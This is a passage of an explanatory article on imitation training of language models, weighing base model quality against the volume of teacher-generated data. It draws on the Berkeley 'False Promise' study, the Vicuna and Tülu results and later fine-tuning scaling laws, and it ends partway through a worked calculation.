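# Base model quality versus the amount of imitation data in models trained to copy stronger models

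## What imitation training is and what can be scaled in it

Imitation training is a way of improving a language model by having it copy a better one. A developer sends a large number of requests to a strong model, keeps the answers, and trains a weaker model to give the same answers. The method is cheap and needs very little human writing, and since early 2023 developers have used it to build many chatbots from freely available models. A developer who wants a better copy can either collect more answers or start from a better base model.

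### Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A model with "7B" in its name has seven billion parameters.

Most of the training is pretraining. The network processes an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but continues documents instead of answering people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama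 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which started from that base model and had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

That further training is called fine-tuning. It uses a much smaller set of texts, typically requests paired with good answers. According to Lambert, it keeps the objective of pretraining but takes steps ten to a hundred times smaller. People can write the answers, which is slow and expensive, or another model can generate them.

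### Imitation step by step

Imitation training fine-tunes a base model, the student, on answers from another model, the teacher. The fine-tuned student is called an imitation model.

The developer first needs prompts. Sometimes suitable inputs already exist, such as tweets to classify. If not, a model can write them. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with 175 human-written pairs of instruction and answer, then used samples of these to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more, reaching 52,000 instructions. Developers can also collect conversations that other people have already had with the teacher, which supply both prompts and answers without any new queries. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website, ShareGPT.

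Next come the teacher's answers, which the developer stores as plain text, usually after throwing out the bad ones. Then the student trains on the pairs. For each token of each answer, it has to predict that token from the prompt and from the part of the answer that precedes it. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

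Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the imitation dataset, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the teacher's answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. Within the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token at position $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset. The logarithm turns each probability into a penalty. A probability of 0.05 for the teacher's token adds about 3.0 to the loss, while a probability of 0.5 adds only about 0.7.

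The sum covers only answer tokens. The student receives the prompt as context, but the loss does not penalize it for failing to predict the prompt, because the goal is to imitate the teacher's answers, not its users' writing. *SODA* (2026), a paper on learning from models that expose only their text, writes the loss in an equivalent form and treats it as the standard baseline for such work, citing Alpaca and Vicuna among the projects that use it.

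The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct, so the student is trained to copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its insights. It also doesn't distinguish content from style. If a 200-token answer depends on one date, the date may account for only one or two of the 200 terms, though probably large ones, because dates are much harder to predict than polite phrasing and list formatting.

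### How this differs from classical distillation

People in the field now often call all of this distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, for instance, gives the word's everyday meaning as using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one. The original meaning was narrower, and the difference affects how much a student can learn from each example.

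Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the whole probability distribution of a large one, including the probabilities of wrong answers. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times greater than it gives "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the large network generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not. Because such probabilities are often too small to influence training, Hinton et al. divided the raw scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, which makes the distribution more even.

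On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer data. After they corrected a single bias term, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, though it had never trained on one. These results show that a full probability distribution can carry a lot of information, but digits are an easy problem and the student was not much smaller than its teacher, so we shouldn't expect language models to reproduce the numbers.

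For a language model, the classical loss on one answer looks like this:

$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$V$ is the vocabulary and $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$. Setting $q$ to 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for all others reduces the inner sum to one term, which gives the imitation loss.

Training on a teacher's text instead of its probability distributions is older than chatbots. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) trained translation models on the teacher's highest-rated output, found by searching candidate sentences. Matching the teacher's distribution over complete outputs would have meant summing over every possible sentence, which, as Lambert explains, no computer can do. Kim and Rush used text for convenience, but developers who copy a commercial model have no alternative because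 they can't see its next-token probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that the interfaces to such models conceal these probabilities, along with the training data and the architecture.

In principle, losing the teacher's probabilities only adds noise, because each answer is a single random draw from the teacher's distribution. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, sampling each answer from that distribution, the average imitation loss would approach the classical distillation loss. More imitation data should therefore make up for the missing probabilities, which gives at least some reason to expect that adding data will help.

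No amount of sampling would fix another weakness: the student is trained only to continue the teacher's text but has to continue its own in use. One odd token puts it in a position unlike any it trained on, where the next error is more likely. In an older result from robotics-style imitation learning, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the sequence length. Lambert cites this as an analogy for language models, not as a guarantee. Having the teacher score text the student wrote is a remedy, but its usual form again requires the teacher's probabilities.

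### Data volume and base model quality

Gudibande and colleagues note that earlier work on copying models behind an interface mostly trained the student from scratch, so the model owner's main secret was its training data. Imitation models of the 2023 kind start from a pretrained base model, so the quality of the base model and the amount of imitation data can be increased separately.

Imitation data volume is the number of teacher-written examples, or tokens, in the fine-tuning set. Lambert puts the Alpaca dataset at around 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training models to reason, at around 10 billion. Gudibande and colleagues tested amounts from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

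Base model quality is how capable the pretrained student is before imitation training. It depends on parameter count, pretraining data and training method. Researchers usually vary the parameter count because it is easy to measure and model families come in several sizes. Gudibande and colleagues did this too, and said they were using size as a proxy for quality. The proxy is imperfect because two models of equal size can differ a lot in quality if one had better data.

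Pretraining a base model takes far more computing and data than fine-tuning it to imitate a stronger model. LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) for pretraining LLaMA 7B, the Meta base model under Alpaca, on about a trillion tokens. Fine-tuning Alpaca took eight processors three hours, or 24 GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore used roughly 3,400 times as much computing time and 100,000 times as many tokens. A small laboratory can multiply its imitation data by ten over a weekend, but it generally can't pretrain a better base model and has to wait for someone else to release one. It therefore matters a great deal whether more imitation data can substitute for a better base model.

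The answer may also depend on what the student is supposed to copy. Targeted imitation copies the teacher on one task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or answering factual questions about things with a Wikipedia page. Broad imitation copies the teacher's behaviour across every kind of request. Gudibande and colleagues, who call the two "local" and "broad-coverage", consider the broad kind difficult because the developer has to collect an extremely diverse dataset and the student has to generalise as the teacher does to all the requests that the dataset missed. A few thousand examples may cover most of a narrow task, but it is hard to define coverage for general conversation.

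### Measuring the result

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- Natural Questions has factual questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks, with automatic tests to check whether the code works.
- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
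- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard contest for high-school students, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

A raw score says little about imitation unless the scores of the base model and the teacher stand beside it. A convenient summary is the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{imitation model} - \text{base model}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base model}}$$

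If the base model scores 20, the teacher 40 and the imitation model 25, imitation has closed a quarter of the gap. Fine-tuning sometimes makes the model worse, and the share is then negative.

### Why the question arose in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and its parameters leaked to the public within about a week. For the first time, anyone with a few graphics processors could experiment on a capable base model.

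Alpaca followed on 13 March. The data had cost under 500 dollars and the training under 100. Five of the student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by this themselves, and cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did. It gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, in a perfectly well-written answer. (The capital is Dodoma.)

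LMSYS released Vicuna on 30 March with a bolder claim, that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality and cost about $300 to train. LMSYS marked the quality figure with an asterisk and called the test "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had graded pairs of answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. But LLaMA-13B, the base model with no fine-tuning, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, which by the same arithmetic makes it 74% as good as Vicuna. Vicuna's own total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. Scores like these can rank chatbots roughly, but they can't support a claim about percentages of quality. LMSYS also noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

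In early April, an engineer at Google argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo leaked, and SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, while making clear that it disagreed. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the writer as Luke Sernau. The engineer described the best open models as "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and expected this to continue. He argued that because fine-tuning runs cost about 100 dollars and build on one another, their combined effect would soon outweigh the disadvantage of starting from a smaller model.

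Gudibande and colleagues tested a version of this claim within weeks and found that more imitation data barely changed benchmark scores, while larger base models raised them steadily. Their result leaves two questions. The first is which factor matters more for an imitation model's quality when the kind of data and the breadth of the task vary. The second, if the base model matters most, is whether a teacher's answers can give a student abilities it did not have. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it the format in which to show them.

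## The 2023 Berkeley experiment

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text. They then measured how close the fine-tuned models came to ChatGPT, using human raters, GPT-4 as a judge and standard benchmarks.

The preprint appeared in May 2023. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published a revised version the next year as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). The revision adds a mathematics benchmark and a summarisation task, and has a rewritten abstract. The results that appear in both versions agree, but the summarisation task complicates the main finding.

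### The imitation data

For broad imitation, the researchers gathered conversations that ChatGPT's users had already put online. Their dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, has three parts:

- about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, out of 90,000 before the removal of duplicates and non-English text
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public corpus for comparing ChatGPT's answers with people's
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers

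The same group had already built a chatbot, Koala, from a smaller collection of this kind. AIhub's *Koala a dialogue model for academic research* (2023) reports that the group deliberately chose quality over quantity for that collection.

The requests in ShareGPT-Mix are varied. The researchers compared each query with the most similar other query using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. The average score was 8%, against 61% for a similarly sized sample of an older instruction dataset. They also sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand. About 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and 16% were about code. Another 14% weren't in English, so the language filter evidently missed some. None of their categories covers mathematics or step-by-step reasoning.

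For targeted imitation, ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answers. The researchers took ten question-answer pairs from the validation set of Natural Questions, such as one asking for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They put five at random into a prompt and asked ChatGPT for similar pairs with answers of only a few words. Repeating this gave them about 6,000 examples, which they called NQ-synthetic. At perhaps 20 tokens a pair, that is about 120,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the largest broad dataset.

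### Training and tests

Each student went through its data once. Each update used 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose from zero over the first 1,000 updates.

A thousand updates cover about 66 million tokens. If every run followed the same schedule, the runs with less data than that ended while their updates were still small, so the students with more data also received larger updates. The larger updates should have helped them learn, which makes undertraining a less likely explanation for the flat benchmark curves. But they could also have moved the students further from the base model and made them forget more.

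The MMLU prompts included five sample questions, the Natural Questions prompts included three, and the HumanEval prompts included none. The conference version of the paper adds GSM8K, with six worked solutions in the prompt.

For the human evaluation, about 70 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared a student model's answer with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority rating was used. The researchers removed prompts that resembled the training data. They also removed coding prompts, because they didn't think crowdworkers could review code reliably. Excluding code was reasonable, but it removed a subject in which wrong answers are relatively easy to expose.

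### Raters and benchmarks disagreed

The quality of the imitation models at first surprised the researchers. The base models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

This figure counts ties in the student's favour, so it doesn't mean that the students beat ChatGPT 70% of the time. If two models were equally good and workers called 40% of pairs a tie, each model would score 70%. The result therefore suggests that raters found the students and ChatGPT about equally good on prompts without code.

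The benchmarks gave a much less flattering picture:

| Measure | More imitation data | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | levels off quickly | rises |
| GPT-4 as judge | roughly flat | rises |
| MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K | little gain, or a fall | rises |
| Natural Questions | falls | rises |

The curves for varying amounts of imitation data are all for LLaMA 13B. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', though GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answers somewhat more often.

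One example in the paper shows how a student model could get good ratings for wrong answers. The question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training a system by reward. ChatGPT gives an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary, and most of it is correct. The student's answer has the same three parts and the same confident tone. But its first point is that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic, and the rest of the answer is no better. A rater with a few minutes and no background in the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

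### What the added data taught

The students did learn from the extra data. Gudibande and colleagues compared the style of each student's answers with ChatGPT's at three amounts of data. They also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity because ChatGPT's own answers vary in style.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
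|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 (no comparison with ChatGPT's answer) | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

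List use shows the clearest steady learning, rising from 13% to 81%, which is 97% of the way to the ceiling. Tone is at the ceiling after 20 million tokens. This is a problem for anyone relying on human ratings, because the student's answers sound confident long before they match ChatGPT's in anything else.

Word overlap follows a different pattern, rising by 21 points over the first 20 million tokens but only 2 over the next 130 million, and ending 77% of the way to the ceiling. It depends more than the other four measures on what an answer is about. The slowdown fits the idea that the students had no style left to learn and weren't picking up much content, though word overlap is a crude measure of content.

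The added data also made the students' outputs less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts chosen to provoke offensive text. The students had learned to decline prompts as ChatGPT does. That alone is useful to a developer with a strong base model and no money for human annotators.

### Natural Questions, worked through

The Natural Questions table is the most informative in the paper because it compares broad and targeted imitation on the same two base models. ChatGPT scored 31.

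| Base model | No imitation | ShareGPT-Mix | NQ-synthetic | Gap closed, ShareGPT-Mix | Gap closed, NQ-synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | −50% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | −45% | 64% |

Targeted imitation closed (22 − 17) / (31 − 17) = 36% of the gap with ChatGPT for the 7B model and (27 − 20) / (31 − 20) = 64% for the 13B model. Part of this difference arises because the 13B model started closer to ChatGPT and had a smaller gap to close. The scores are also whole numbers, so rounding alone could change each percentage by several percentage points.

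The 7B model fine-tuned on 6,000 targeted examples scored 22, while the 13B model with no fine-tuning scored 20. Here, the targeted examples helped more than nearly doubling the number of parameters. Moving from 7B to 13B added 3 points without fine-tuning and 5 points with either dataset, while switching from ShareGPT-Mix to NQ-synthetic added 12 points at both sizes. On this benchmark, the choice of data mattered more than twice as much as the choice between these two base models, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the base model decides everything.

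The broad data may have lowered the students' scores by making them forget facts, but it is at least as likely that the students gave correct answers in the wrong format. The benchmark counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference answer, and the prompt asks for one or two words. One seed question is when the LA Dodgers last won the World Series, and the reference answer is 1988. A student that gives the right year in a full sentence gets no credit. ShareGPT teaches students to write long replies, with answers averaging 358 tokens in the copy used by Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a tension between conversational training data and the form of the benchmarks.

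The same reasoning makes the targeted gains less impressive. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested the base models on Natural Questions without fine-tuning, varying the number of sample questions in the prompt. With no sample questions, the 7B model scored 16.8 and the 13B model 20.1. With five, they scored 22.0 and 28.1. Five examples in a prompt raised scores about as much as 6,000 examples of targeted imitation, and 64 examples raised them further, to 26.1 and 31.9.

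The prompts weren't the same in the two papers, so the match is only approximate. The Berkeley paper also describes its prompts inconsistently, with three sample questions in the set-up but none (zero-shot) in the table's caption. The base scores of 17 and 20 agree with Touvron and colleagues' zero-shot figures, so the caption is probably right. If it is, much of what NQ-synthetic taught LLaMA may have been how to answer this kind of question using facts it already had.

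### A task on which broad data did help

In both versions of the paper, the researchers wrote that broad imitation did not raise accuracy on any benchmark they measured. The summarisation task in the conference version doesn't fit that statement. They had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages from a dataset of Reddit posts, trained students on the summaries, and tested the students on news articles. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words a summary shares with a reference summary.

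LLaMA 7B's score rose from 22.2 to 28.7 with the broad ShareGPT-Mix data and to 29.2 with the targeted summaries, closing 37% and 40% of the gap to ChatGPT, which scored 39.9. The 13B model rose from 27.3 to 30.7 with broad data and to 33.6 with targeted data, closing 27% and about half of the gap. For the 7B model, the gain from broad data was 93% as large as the gain from targeted data and enough to overtake the untuned 13B model, though Gudibande and colleagues describe the gains from broad data as slight.

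Only about 4% of the categorised ShareGPT queries were requests for summaries, so coverage alone doesn't explain the gain on summarisation very well. A likelier reason is that summarising depends less on stored facts. The article is in the prompt, and the student model mainly has to write something of the right length and shape, which directly improves its ROUGE score. Whatever the cause, how much broad imitation helps depends heavily on what the test measures.

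### The comparison of base models

The rising curves in the paper come from three base models, and GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in much more than size. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from millions of web pages, leaving out Wikipedia (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts the total at 40 gigabytes. LLaMA's training data run to several terabytes, and Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub each supplied 4.5% of the training mix.

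The step from GPT-2 to LLaMA more than quadrupled the parameters, increased the training text roughly a hundredfold, and added the sources that Natural Questions and HumanEval draw on. These curves can't show how much each change contributed.

Only the comparison between the 7B and 13B models isolates the effect of size, and it covers slightly less than a doubling of parameters. Touvron and colleagues trained both models on a trillion tokens of the same data mixture, with the same learning rate.

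This is a problem for claims about size, but less of one for the claim Gudibande and colleagues made, which was about base model quality in general. Later experiments that separate size from pretraining data support the broader claim. Wang and colleagues found large differences among base models of about 7 billion parameters after identical fine-tuning.

The two sets of curves also measure different things. The data curve shows what imitation contributes, because the base model stays fixed as data is added. Changing the base model also changes the starting score, so the base curve would rise even if imitation contributed nothing. On Natural Questions, the 13B student trained on broad data beat the 7B student by 5 points, but the 13B base model was already 3 points ahead before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on that data, ShareGPT-Mix, lowered the score at both sizes, so on this test a better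 base model raised the starting score but didn't make broad imitation effective.

That is still good advice for someone who only wants the best chatbot, because only the final score matters to them. But we can learn less from it about how imitation works than it seems.

### Two conflicting results from June 2023

Within about a month, two papers had fine-tuned the same LLaMA models on ShareGPT conversations and found that MMLU scores rose.

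*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the group behind Vicuna, is the more direct challenge because it varies the amount of data. The last column below shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten.

| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA 7B | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8M | 37.3 | 5.95 |
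| First turn of every conversation | 184M | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| All conversations | 370M | 47.1 | 6.00 |

GPT-4's grades followed the same pattern as in the Berkeley experiment. Nearly all of the gain came from the smallest dataset, and using 77 times as much data added nothing. MMLU scores, by contrast, kept rising with more data. Training on all the data raised the 7B model to 47.0, the same score as the 13B base model, and closed 34% of its gap to GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0. It raised the 13B model to 52.1, closing 22% of its gap.

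The datasets in the table differ in more than size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smallest is weighted towards long conversations with GPT-4, and the model trained on it made five passes through the data instead of three. The kind of data clearly matters too, since the same base model scored 40.1 with Alpaca's 4.4 million tokens, higher than with the 4.8 million tokens of selected conversations. Still, the 12-point rise is large, and the Berkeley curves show no rise close to that size.

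The amount of training is the most obvious difference. Three passes over 370 million tokens come to about 1.1 billion, more than seven times the longest Berkeley run. The learning schedules also differed, and ShareGPT-Mix included HC3 and Discord text. Any of these could be responsible.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT and tested it more widely. MMLU rose from 42.3 to 49.3, GSM8K from 14.5 to 27.0, and a version of HumanEval that allows ten attempts from 28.6 to 34.1. These gains closed 27%, 20% and 9% of the gap to ChatGPT, respectively. Some of the MMLU gain probably comes from familiarity with the format, because Wang and colleagues gave no sample questions, and the base model scores 47.0 when given five.

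The model's score fell sharply on one benchmark, TyDiQA, from 43.2 to 30.5. TyDiQA asks for short answers from a passage in one of 11 languages. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with almost no multilingual text had caused forgetting. Long, chatty answers would also lower the score, as they would on Natural Questions. LLaMA 65B lost even more (56.8 to 31.6), so a stronger base model did not prevent the drop.

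Wang and colleagues responded directly to the Berkeley paper. They agreed that open datasets hadn't brought student models close to the best commercial models, but argued that imitation data could produce significant gains if the data covered a wide enough range of skills. Their best GSM8K result from a single dataset, 40.0, came from worked solutions written by people, and ShareGPT-Mix probably had few of these. They also agreed that the base model matters, calling the choice "paramount". The June papers therefore don't contradict the Berkeley finding about base models, but they cast doubt on the flatness of the data curves, at least for MMLU.

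### What the Berkeley group concluded

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation closes little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data don't heavily cover, and that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole. They never claimed the popular version of the result, that imitation data do nothing and only the base model matters.

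According to the preprint's abstract, developers using current methods could bridge the gap with either better base models or "an unwieldy amount of imitation data". The conference abstract is more positive about imitation in general, noting that it helps models follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but it omits the data option and states that the gap "cannot be bridged merely by adding more imitation data". That claim is stronger than the experiments support. The body of the conference paper keeps the original caveat that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weaker base model would take an extremely large and diverse dataset, much closer to the scale of pretraining.

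Neither version of the paper specifies how much imitation data would be "unwieldy". LLaMA's pretraining used about 6,700 times as many tokens as the largest imitation run. Performance stayed flat up to 150 million imitation tokens, but that is weak evidence about what would happen at ten or a hundred billion.

The researchers listed other reasons for caution. Some of the benchmark questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would inflate its scores and widen the gap between it and the student models. The researchers also used only simple methods to collect data, and they trained the students only on ChatGPT's text, when they could also have used ChatGPT to judge and correct the students' own answers.

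From the capability gap, the Berkeley researchers concluded that a company with a much stronger base model has an advantage that copying won't easily remove, while a company that fine-tunes a public base model on private data is more exposed to copying. This is a fairly good reply to the Google memo's case for cheap fine-tuning.

They went further and proposed an explanation for the flat curves, agreeing with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. The curves fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the dataset happened to contain few of the facts and methods the benchmarks test.

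## How much data a larger base model is worth

If the Berkeley curves were flat because ShareGPT-Mix contained little of what the benchmarks test, scores should rise when the added examples do match the test. They do rise, and predictably enough that researchers have fitted formulas to the gains. With a formula that covers both data and model size, a developer can calculate how many times larger the fine-tuning dataset would have to be to match the gain from doubling the size of the base model.

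Most of these formulas come from fine-tuning on ordinary datasets, not on a teacher's answers. Both kinds of fine-tuning use the same training loss, so the formulas are a reasonable, though not definitive, guide to imitation.

### Accuracy and the number of task examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, using from 100 to at most about 10,000 examples. The tasks included GSM8K's word problems, coding, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require chaining two facts, such as what government position was held by the woman who played a certain film role. The models went through their data three times, and the test prompts contained no sample questions.

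Accuracy followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

$P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Under this formula, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $b$ is 7.66, so each doubling raises accuracy by about 9.5% of its current value. The increase is almost the same for multihop questions, 6% for instruction-following with the better of two datasets, and 3% for coding.

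The researchers also compared models of different sizes within a family. These are the GSM8K accuracies that their fitted curves give:

| Base model | 100 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53% | 86% |

Larger models gained more points from the same data. In the Llama 2 family, going from 100 to 7,500 examples added 11 points at 7B, 16 at 13B and 38 at 70B. Larger models did not always gain more proportionally. Over the same range, accuracy rose by a factor of 1.8 for Llama 3 8B and only 1.6 for Llama 3 70B.

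On the same curves, Llama 2 7B needs about 5,300 examples to reach the 20% that Llama 2 13B reaches with 100. As a rough first estimate, nearly doubling the model's size helped as much here as using more than 50 times the data.

These curves shouldn't be extrapolated much further. The curve for Llama 3 70B reaches 100% accuracy at about 30,000 examples, so the law must break down before that. The 70B fits also rest on less data, because the researchers limited the number of runs at that size due to cost. But when they repeated the maths test on GSM1k, a privately held set of similar problems, the 8B model showed a similar trend, so the gains are unlikely to come from test questions that leaked into pretraining.

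### What the extra examples improved

A rising curve could still mean that the models were only getting better at the answer format. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues took the wrong answers that Llama 3 models gave after training on 0, 100 or 1,000 examples, or on the full set. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, label each answer with one or more kinds of mistake.

Formatting improved quickly and had largely levelled off by 100 examples. Reasoning errors and arithmetic errors in the maths answers kept falling to the end of the data.

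The paper supports this with correlations. For the 8B model, reasoning errors track total mistakes slightly more closely than format errors do on maths (an r² of 0.98 against 0.93), and clearly more closely on multihop questions (0.99 against 0.83). These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on about four training levels, and because most wrong answers contain some reasoning error, so reasoning errors and total mistakes would rise and fall together in almost any case. It is more convincing that accuracy nearly doubled after around 100 examples, when it should have stopped rising if the examples had taught only format. It is a separate question whether the base model could already reason this way but did so unreliably, and that question is the core of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis.

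The kind of example also mattered a great deal when the number of examples was fixed. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen chat examples, and other copies on 1,000 examples from a single task. On GSM8K, the chat-trained model scored 14.7% and the maths-trained model 46.5%. On multihop questions, the scores were 21% and 36%. Some of the maths gap may come from format, because only the maths-trained model had seen how a GSM8K answer is supposed to end, but format seems unlikely to explain all 32 points.

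GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to the same maths problems, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. It preferred the chat-trained model's answers on 84.4% of them and the maths-trained model's on 0.24%, with no winner on the rest, even though the chat-trained model was less accurate. A developer who relied only on these verdicts would have discarded the better model. The chat-trained model's answers were presumably fuller and friendlier, while GSM8K's solutions are terse chains of sub-questions. The judge did better on multihop questions, where it favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

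In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023), maths and coding kept improving as the data grew, while general abilities, such as following instructions and suiting users, levelled off after roughly a thousand samples. Larger models generally did better with the same amount of data. The plateau in general abilities matches results from the group behind Vicuna, where GPT-4's grades for chat stopped rising after the smallest dataset.

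The experiment also mixed the kinds of data, which improved the abilities when examples were scarce but made them conflict when examples were plentiful. A developer who wants to copy a broad range of a teacher's abilities therefore can't predict the result by adding up the gains from separate maths, coding and chat sets.

### Doubling the model or doubling the data

Fitting one formula to both factors requires varying both over a wide range. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Google did this in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024). They pretrained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, holding the other settings constant, and fine-tuned them on English-to-German translation, English-to-Chinese translation, and summarisation in four languages. When they updated all the parameters, they used between 100,000 and 25 million examples, depending on the task.

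The formula they settled on is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}\,D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on test text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, and $A$ sets the overall scale. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly the loss responds to model size and to data.

Everything above $E$ is reducible loss, and that is the part to compare. Doubling the model divides it by $2^{\alpha}$, and doubling the data divides it by $2^{\beta}$. For English to German, $\alpha$ is 0.52 and $\beta$ is 0.15. If the reducible loss starts at 1.00, then:

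- doubling the model takes it to $2^{-0.52} \approx 0.70$, a cut of 30%
- doubling the data takes it to $2^{-0.15} \approx 0.90$, a cut of 10%

To match the bigger model using data alone, the developer has to multiply the data by some factor $k$ with $k^{\beta} = 2^{\alpha}$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = 2^{\alpha/\beta} = 2^{0.52/0.15} \approx 11$$

One doubling of the model is thus worth about eleven times the data. The same calculation for the other tasks gives smaller numbers:

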